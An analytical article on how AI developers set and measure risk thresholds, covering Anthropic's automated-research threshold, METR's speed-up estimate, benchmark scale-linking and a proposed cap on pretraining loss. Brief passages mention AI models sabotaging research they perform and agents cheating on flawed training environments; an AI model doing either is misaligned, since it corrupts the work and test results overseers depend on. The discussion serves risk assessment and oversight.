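The revision changed the result in the second case. Anthropic's reason is that if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue instead of accelerating. The company wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster rate.

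There is good reason to look at overall progress. If it is no faster than before, safety researchers have as much time as before to prepare for each new level of ability. Anthropic can also measure past progress from its records, but it has to guess how fast progress would be without AI.

However, the slowdown may be temporary. Suppose a chip shortage stops growth in computing power while AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3× to 9× a year. When the shortage ends, computing power grows 3× a year again and total growth jumps from 9× to 27× a year, although AI has become no better at research. The old wording would have given a warning during the shortage, but under the new wording the threshold would not have been crossed even after the shortage ended.

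A model that does much of a company's research also has more chances to sabotage that research, however fast it is progressing. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI that partly covers this danger.

The revision is therefore defensible as a way to detect runaway progress, but Anthropic still needs an earlier warning that AI is taking over its research. The company writes that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one candidate, the share of AI research that AI itself performs. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's first figure. A threshold of, say, 50 percent would depend on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and decides who led each one, but not on how fast AI progressed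 in the past.

### A measurement of 1.9 against a line at 2

METR had criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, though it agreed that the risk from the models of the time was very low (METR, 2026). From August to October, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure the speed-up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

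They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Much of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale of general ability. The last column below converts METR's estimates from that index into scale-ups, assuming that a normal year brings 9×:

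| Estimate | Times the earlier rate | Equivalent scale-up |
|---|---|---|
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 | 22× |
| Anthropic's models, low end of the 95% range | 1.5 | 27× |
| Anthropic's models, central estimate | 1.9 | 65× |
| Doubling, as in the threshold | 2.0 | 81× |
| Anthropic's models, high end of the 95% range | 2.8 | 470× |

That range is too wide to tell from the index alone whether progress has doubled. The result also depends on where the baseline ends. In earlier figures for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.86× if the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and at 4.28× if it began with Opus 4.6.

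METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is running at 2.0 times the earlier rate, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the rate without AI would be about 1.2. On a strict reading of the July wording, the threshold is double that, or 2.4, so Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast as before and still be below it. But its programmers were already using AI tools during the baseline period, so the true rate without AI may have been lower, which would bring the company closer to the threshold.

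People who know the subject well have reached different conclusions:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| July | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 does not cross the threshold |
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI speeds up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Anthropic's private version of the report | The best estimate is just below 2, but exceeding 2 is plausible |
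| November | Anthropic's securities filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November | METR | The July models may plausibly have crossed it already |
| November | Ajeya Cotra | Anthropic has already crossed it |

The July ruling comes from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, which also found that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report and adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the securities filing. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the private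 evidence.

The filing may matter more than its cautious wording suggests, because under the policy a doubling counts if Anthropic observes *or expects* it. A company that says it may imminently meet the threshold is close to expecting a doubling, and would find it hard to justify waiting for another year of data.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence to avoid helping other developers move faster. This worry is legitimate if the evidence reveals how to speed up research, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

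Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company as treating a doubling only as a potential early warning. The most serious danger it describes is an effective scale-up of 10³ to 10¹⁰ within a year. If a normal year brings 9×, the lower end of that range is about 3.1 times the normal rate, only slightly above the multiple of 3 that METR would not have found surprising. The warning may therefore come late, especially because the estimate describes past progress and the rate may have risen since.

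Mowshowitz finds the new wording of the research threshold acceptable, though harder to parse. But he expects companies to modify a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that they must sometimes loosen a rule, but wants much stronger evidence for doing so when a decision is pending. That objection applies even to a well-reasoned change like the July revision, which Anthropic made only months before it had to tell investors that it might meet the threshold.

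### When rivals become the baseline

A developer can also compare its model with those of its competitors. Suppose a freely available model already gives attackers a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A second model with the same abilities and safeguards may add very little risk, because anyone can already get the same help. A company that withheld the second model would then lose customers and barely reduce the danger. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems "unavoidably" pose.

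It is hard to decide which risks are unavoidable. Each developer may be unable to stop its rivals, but if they all release models on the grounds that the others will, they all contribute to a danger that none of them counts as its own. Small increases also add up. Suppose each release is 20 percent more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available, and everyone accepts 20 percent as marginal. After ten releases, the danger is 6.2 times what it was, even though nobody agreed to an increase that large.

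The argument is also much weaker for accidents and loss of control than for misuse. An attacker needs only one helpful model, so a second adds little risk. But one developer's accident doesn't make another's less likely. If five developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of an AI system, the chance that at least one loses control is 4.9 percent.

Anthropic sets conditions on marginal reasoning. If it judges the risk from the industry's AI systems to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its report must compare its models and precautions with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what Anthropic did to alert the public and governments. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve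 the report, instead of only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks from its models even when they add little to the total.

The extra analysis is required only once Anthropic itself judges the absolute risk to be high, so a lower rating avoids it. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz would have been inclined to call it "medium", and points out that these words have no strict definitions. A company could honestly keep choosing "low" while the danger increased, much as an exam can be given the same letter grade after the grading standard changes.

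OpenAI's framework also allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce its own change and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Under that last condition, OpenAI can't match the least careful company, but it can still lower its safeguards as that company lowers its own. A fixed minimum standard would prevent this, but it would sometimes require OpenAI to hold back a model when doing so makes nobody safer.

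### People as the baseline

Many capability thresholds compare AI with human experts, who seem a steadier baseline than rival models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how quickly models are overtaking human experts. Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Once a model outscores the experts on a test, the experts' score can no longer show how dangerous the next model is, though it may still serve as a minimum.

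The human baseline moves when people's jobs change. Suppose a researcher's work consists of 100 tasks and AI can do 60 of them. The company gives those 60 to AI, and the researcher takes on 60 new ones that AI can't yet do. AI now does more work, but it can do none of the researcher's current tasks. A threshold that requires AI to replace a company's entire research staff could become harder to reach even as AI improves.

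Anthropic has partly avoided this by testing models on problems its staff solved in the past, which stay the same when jobs change. Mowshowitz reports that the company's unreleased Model 2 found the causes of 62.8 percent of these problems, compared with 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic thinks 85 percent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff. But the company left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. If it removes more each time models improve, the test will become harder, and scoring 85 percent will require a more capable model than it does now.

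### When the next model arrives before the results

Researchers measure uplift directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing how many succeed. The group without the model is the baseline, so the result is clear only if that group has the tools the threshold specifies. The groups being compared must also work under the same conditions, including the same number of days. Anthropic's virus-reconstruction trial did not meet this requirement when it compared two models.

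Small trials often give ambiguous results because they can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a laboratory procedure without AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase to 20 percent at the usual significance level, researchers need about 200 people in each group. With 50 in each, they can reliably detect only an increase to about 32 percent. A small trial can therefore miss a doubling of the number of people able to do something dangerous. Laboratory space and supervision for 400 novices are expensive, and hardly anyone could run such a trial for every new model.

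Large trials also take time, as Anthropic found with the laboratory trial it supported. Suppose a trial takes nine months from the choice of model to the final result. At the normal rate of progress in Anthropic's example, the newest model will by then have the equivalent of about 5 times the computing power of the tested model. At double that rate, it will have the equivalent of 27 times as much.

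A late result is still useful if it is alarming. If an old model doubled the number of novices who succeeded, a stronger one with the same safeguards will probably help at least as much, and the developer should act. A reassuring result is much less useful, because it applies only to a model the developer has already replaced. Researchers can shorten the delay by recruiting volunteers and measuring the control group before a new model is ready, though they then have to show that the two groups are comparable.

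Trials are even less practical for novel weapons, because testing that threshold directly would mean giving well-funded teams months to design one while limiting a control group to the AI models of 2023. Developers have to rely on narrower tests and expert opinion instead. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. It made this judgment "with some uncertainty" and released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

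## How can old and new AI tests be put on one scale?

Epoch AI finds that AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A developer with a threshold on a saturated benchmark then has to work out the equivalent score on a new one. Exam boards do this by putting some of the same questions in both tests, but AI testers can give the same model both tests. A saved copy of a model doesn't improve with practice or get tired, as a student might, so any difference between its scores comes from the tests or from chance.

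### From 73 percent to 27 percent

The usual statistical method is item response theory, which began in educational testing. It gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the question's sharpness. Sharpness is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. AI researchers often apply the formula to a whole test, using the model's score as the chance of success.

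Suppose the old test has a = 1 and b = 0. A model that scores 88 percent on it has an ability of 2, because 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. The same model scores 50 percent on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is also 2. If both tests are equally sharp, scores correspond like this:

| Ability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |

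A developer with a risk threshold of 73 percent on the old test has to move it to 27 percent on the new one. If it kept the threshold at 73 percent, it would not act until a model reached an ability of 3, which corresponds to 95 percent on the old test.

One shared model is too few for this conversion, because its score of 50 percent on the new test is consistent with any value of a, the test's sharpness. If a were 2 instead of 1, the line would fall at 12 percent. A second shared model could determine a. A model that scores 50 percent on the old test should score about 12 percent on the new test if a is 1, but only about 2 percent if a is 2.

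Chance adds further error. If the new test has 40 questions, a model that scores 50 percent on it could easily have a true success rate of 35 or 65 percent, so the converted line could be anywhere from 17 to 41 percent.

### Joining dozens of tests

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. They used a computer to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes (their term for sharpness) that best reproduced those scores. This lets researchers compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks.

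A scale like this has no natural zero or unit. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 5 to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this approach with regularly updated data and a more convenient scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, and it gives a range of plausible values for each model.

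Epoch AI gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A line at 72 percent on ARC-AGI therefore corresponds to 59 percent on WeirdML, although the two tests have no questions in common.

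A threshold set at a fixed ECI value would still drift. Epoch AI fits all the models and tests together, so new results can shift the scores of old models, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two reference points. Suppose new data widen the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10 percent, while the gap between GPT-5 and a newer model stays the same. Because the index fixes the first gap at 20 points, the newer model's score drops from 165 to 163.6. If the threshold were 164, the model would no longer be flagged, even though nobody had tested it again. A developer could avoid this by freezing one version of the index or by recalculating the threshold whenever the index changes.

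The scale is also least reliable for the hardest tests. When even the best models score close to zero, there is little data on how difficult a test is. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. On a test with WeirdML's slope, getting two answers in 100 right instead of one raises a model's estimated score by 8.8 ECI points if that result is the only evidence about the model. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A danger line beyond the range where current models get middling scores is therefore largely an extrapolation.

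### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method for its own risk assessments. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal index (AECI) covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ECI scores.

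According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced the index in its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview to track progress over time. METR's central estimate in the dispute over the automated-research threshold, 1.9 times the earlier rate, came from this index.

The arbitrary zero and unit don't affect the ratio of two rates here, because it stays the same if we add the same number to every score or multiply every score by the same number. Uneven spacing can change it. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 130, 140 and 160. On these scores, the rate of progress doubled from 10 points a year to 20. But if the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests and the third model should have scored 155, progress was only 1.5 times as fast in the second year as in the first.

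A study of AI prices suggests that this kind of error can be large. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated models' quality from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of a given quality fell. The main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (the rankings correlated at 0.998), but it changed the estimated rate by 0.49 log points a year. Anthropic's benchmarks are different and may be cleaner, but a stable ranking would not show that its measured speed-up is right.

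Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method could detect a doubling in the rate of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it did so within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and 54 percent under the worst conditions. They recommend using it as a prompt for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

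On real data, they found that progress among leading models sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so almost all of it falls within this faster period. The recent speed-up would look considerably larger if it were measured against the years before that period.

### METR's new set of tasks

If an item response model fits perfectly, people's estimated abilities should be the same whichever questions they answer. Stata, which makes statistical software, calls this property invariance in its glossary. METR's January 2026 revision of its time-horizon tasks gives an idea of how far AI tests fall short of this.

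The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. It raised the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. METR then re-estimated the task length at which some of its older models succeed half the time:

| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
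| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models had not changed. METR also switched testing software, but its comparisons suggest that this explains only a small part of the shifts. Most came from the new tasks and from chance.

If a developer had set its risk threshold at three hours, GPT-5 would have scored below it on the old tasks (2 hours 18 minutes) and above it on the new ones (3 hours 34 minutes). To keep the old standard, the developer would have to convert the threshold too. Three hours on the old scale lies between the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Interpolating between their new scores on a logarithmic scale moves the threshold to about 4 hours 7 minutes, which puts GPT-5 below it again. But the 95 percent range for GPT-5's new score runs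 from 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours, so the converted threshold is also very uncertain.

No single multiplier would convert the old scale into the new one, since the changes in the table run from −57 to +55 percent. Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so progress looks faster. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and it considers the better task set worth a slight change in what the test measures. That is a sensible choice for research, but even a slight change matters for a threshold when a model is close to it.

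METR re-scored only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the agent software. Others had never been near the frontier, so METR didn't expect them to affect the trend, though they could still have helped connect the two scales at the lower end. Each model that is withdrawn removes a potential link between old and new tests, so a developer that wants to convert its thresholds later needs to keep its old models runnable.

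### Artificial Analysis starts a new scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calculates its main score, the Intelligence Index, as a weighted average of current tests. It replaces tests as they become too easy for models and does not try to keep the score constant. A rebuild in January 2026 lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By June 9, Claude Fable 5 led with 64.9 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company's version history lists four new versions in September.

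The largest of these updates since January came on October 27. Artificial Analysis added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three others. The new leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. If a regulator had set a danger line at 60 in June, Claude Fable 5 would have been above it, but in October no model would have been.

A simple conversion would not fix this, because the gaps between scores grew by different factors:

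| Gap | Before the rebuild | After |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model and best open-weight model | 3 points | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 at lowest and highest effort | 20 points | 29 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol at lowest and highest effort | 10 points | 20 points |

(Effort is a setting for how much work the model puts into an answer.) The first gap quadrupled, the second grew by less than half and the third doubled. The rebuild did not just stretch the scale, because that would have increased all three gaps by the same factor.

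The company also increased the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 45 percent to 60 percent. This change may have widened the first gap, because Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Harder tests may have widened it too, and the totals don't separate the two effects.

CritPt v2, one of the upgraded tests, shows how removing easy questions can lower a score. It has 70 research-level physics questions, but Artificial Analysis left out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent on the other 40. If it can also solve the 30 easier questions every time, it would score 84 percent on the full set. Removing easy questions helps distinguish strong models, but a threshold set on the full test would then need a new number.

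Few models have scores on both scales. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of AI model designs, found on November 2 that only 15 of the 87 models matched to Artificial Analysis pages had a total on the new scale. He keeps the old totals in separate fields and warns that differences between versions may come from the tests as well as the models. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index, it also launched a Progress Index to track models over time on one continuous scale. The Progress Index would be a better starting point for a threshold than the main index, which is designed to compare current models.

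### Rating the task instead of the model

Another approach is to describe what each task demands before any model attempts it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, rates questions on 18 scales, including kinds of reasoning, attention and subject knowledge. Each scale starts at 0, for a question that needs none of that ability, and goes up to 5 or more. On most of the knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to a high school education, level 4 to an undergraduate education and level 5 to graduate study or beyond.

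A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against human judgments. They then gave the questions to a range of AI models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly 4 if it correctly answers half of the questions that demand level 4 on that scale and no more than level 4 on any other. Predictions of whether a model would answer a question correctly were about as accurate with these ratings as with other methods, or more so, and the ratings worked much better on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

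This approach is useful for thresholds because adding new models does not change existing scores. A developer could set its threshold at level 4 in chemistry and level 5 in planning. When the test becomes too easy, the developer could write new questions at the same levels, as licensing boards do, even if every model that took the old test had been withdrawn.

The ratings can drift, however. If a new rating model rates every question half a level lower than the old one did, an AI model at 4.5 would drop to 4.0 even though it answers the same questions correctly. Testers would need to keep a set of questions with agreed ratings and check each new rating model against it.

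Two tasks with the same rating can also differ in difficulty. METR rates tasks by how long they take people, which is also a demand scale because it doesn't depend on how AI models perform. METR's estimates still moved by up to 57 percent when the tasks changed. Zhou and colleagues use more scales, which should help. But when their method scores one ability, it treats a question at level 5 on only that ability's scale the same as a question at level 5 on every scale, though the second is surely harder.

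The first version of the question set has no questions above level 5, so the scores of the strongest models are extrapolations. It also consists of text questions that models answer without tools, so it leaves out most of what an AI agent does when it attacks a computer network. Developers would have to add tasks and scales for that before using it for a cyber threshold.

### A general score and one dangerous skill

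A single number for ability works only to the extent that models good at one thing are also good at others. Ho and colleagues found that this holds fairly well, with exceptions. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI score even if it is very capable in its own field. A model built to design proteins could pose a serious biological risk and still score low on a general index.

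Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for some fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall, because it does less well on other tests. If a model scored 160 in hacking and 155 overall, and the danger line for hacking were 158, the overall score would not show that the model had crossed it.

For cyberattacks, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a Cyber ECI. This index is much closer to what a safety threshold needs, but its benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack, and a real attacker must also find the weakness. Epoch AI scales its field indices to match the general index, so readers can't tell from the scores whether skill in a field is advancing faster or slower than AI in general. A developer would have to connect a Cyber ECI score to actual attacks, such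 as those Astra carried out against a browser and an operating system, before using the score as a safety threshold.

Tests of biological weapons risk are even harder to put on one scale. The most relevant evidence comes from trials with human participants, which typically compare only one or two models. Each new trial may also use different tasks and volunteers. Epoch AI wants at least four usable scores before it places a model on its general scale. Developers could get closer to that number by including one older model in every new trial, but this adds another group of participants to trials that are already too small and too slow.

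## Would a cap on text-prediction error hold better than test scores?

Developers could avoid much of the work of linking old tests to new ones with a measure that needed no exam questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recommends measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen, as AI researchers have done for years. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure.

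### Loss and perplexity

The first and longest stage of a language model's training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = exp(loss)

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens of a text probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 40 percent. The average loss is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.24, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower loss, so developers would cap ability by promising not to go below a set loss.

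Loss saturates much more slowly than a fixed set of questions, because it keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in tokens it already predicts correctly. If the probability of the correct token rises from 90 to 95 percent, the loss on that token falls from 0.105 to 0.051, though both answers would get the same mark on an exam. Even a short text contains thousands of tokens, many of them hard to predict. Testers also don't need to find the best prompt, scaffold or token budget, because they read the probabilities directly from the pretrained model.

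Text written after a model's training data was collected can't be in that data. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training, so they depend on that code staying secret. New text avoids this risk, but its difficulty may change. If AI writes more of the world's code each year, for example, new code may become easier for models to predict, and loss would fall without any gain in ability. Testers could check for this by measuring an old model on both the old and the new text.

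### Pachocki's limits

OpenAI published the text-prediction error, or loss, of 13 models. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest model, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of the fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

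Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Further limits would follow. Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, and the companies may not have long to decide. At the recent pace, loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace.

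*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki concedes. Companies' figures are hard to compare, and the measure leaves out progress after pretraining. Prediction error is also not tied to the tests that developers act on, such as tests of whether a model can break into a network. Nobody knows how low the error can go, either. Some text, such as a name a programmer picked at random, is unpredictable however capable the reader is, so the error has a floor. As models approach it, the error will level off, much as test scores do near 100 percent.

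The detachment from practical tests is the most serious of these problems for a risk threshold. A lender can look up how many borrowers with a score of 660 defaulted, but developers have no such record for a loss of 0.70. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers can record afterwards what models at each level could do, but that record is only useful if models with the same loss have similar abilities.

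### Kaplan's reply

They often don't. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4 and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's index of general ability:

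| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a text-prediction error of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same problem on a smaller scale. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had similar text-prediction errors but scored 130, 133 and 140.

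The main reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3. Developers measure loss before this stage, so it can't reflect what the model learns during it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came after pretraining. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have done little to slow that progress.

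Pachocki describes other training methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. If so, reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities that pretraining has already put there, and a limit on loss would still restrict how far a model could eventually go. But that ceiling on ability may be too high to help. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning and similar methods to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

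Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practices on automatically scored tasks called environments, and it can learn to cheat if the scoring is flawed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of these environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The concern is reasonable given how often agents cheat on tests, but Kaplan's figures measure only how much ability reinforcement learning adds, not how much danger.

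### Making a model look worse

Loss has been a reliable guide to progress partly because developers used it to run their own research, so distorting it would only have misled them. A limit would make loss a high-stakes measure, like a test that decides whether a school is penalized, and companies close to the limit would benefit from a higher loss.

It's easy to raise a model's loss without making the model much less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it gives some tokens in the text zero probability, but it could still be extremely capable.

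Auditors would notice that, but a much milder version would be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give 1 percent of ordinary tokens a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. The loss on each of those tokens rises to 10, which raises the average by about 0.09, to 0.79. At the recent rate of progress, the model then appears to be about seven months less advanced than it is.

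Auditors could read the training code and data, then briefly retrain the model to see whether its loss drops. But some changes that raise loss have legitimate purposes. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, which might worsen its loss on single tokens. Larsen and colleagues doubt that auditors could always say what counts as gaming.

Still, a number is harder to dispute than a company's written case that its model is safe. Although David Manheim questioned the proposal in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he thinks text-prediction error (loss) is harder to game than most alternatives unless a company deliberately sabotages it. That exception matters a great deal when the limit is meant to restrain companies that may not want to comply.

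### Whose tokens, and whose text?

Companies divide text into tokens differently, and Manheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 characters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 330 |
| Total loss | 190 | 190 |
| Loss per token | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Loss per character | 0.19 | 0.19 |

If the limit were 0.70 per token, company B would break it and company A would not, even though their models predict the text equally well. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this. In reply to Manheim's objection, OpenAI staff said such an adjustment would not be hard.

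The same problem can distort a single company's record. GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently than GPT-4 did, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. If the new method produces fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and an uncorrected chart would understate progress around that time.

The choice of text is harder to standardize. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of their curves are therefore comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily create a shared dataset. The third party would have to keep the text secret or replace it regularly, and would need access to each company's pretrained model, because the finished products have been through reinforcement learning. Pachocki's essay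 does not name anyone to do this.

### How fast a fixed limit would drift

Even if companies were honest and used a shared dataset, a limit on loss would allow more capable models each year as other parts of training improved. Vladimir Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, estimates how fast this happens in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. Each had an ECI score and an available base model, which is the version before reinforcement learning. He left out one other candidate, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it was too large for the available computer.

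Ivanov measured the base models' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all published after every model's training data ended, and adjusted for their different tokens. The next step was to fit a straight-line formula:

ECI = constant − *b* × loss + *c* × release date

Here *b* is the number of points a model gains for each unit drop in loss, and *c* is the number it gains for each year later it is released, at the same loss. The formula explained 90 percent of the variation in scores. The estimate for *c* was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent range from 4.8 to 9.0.

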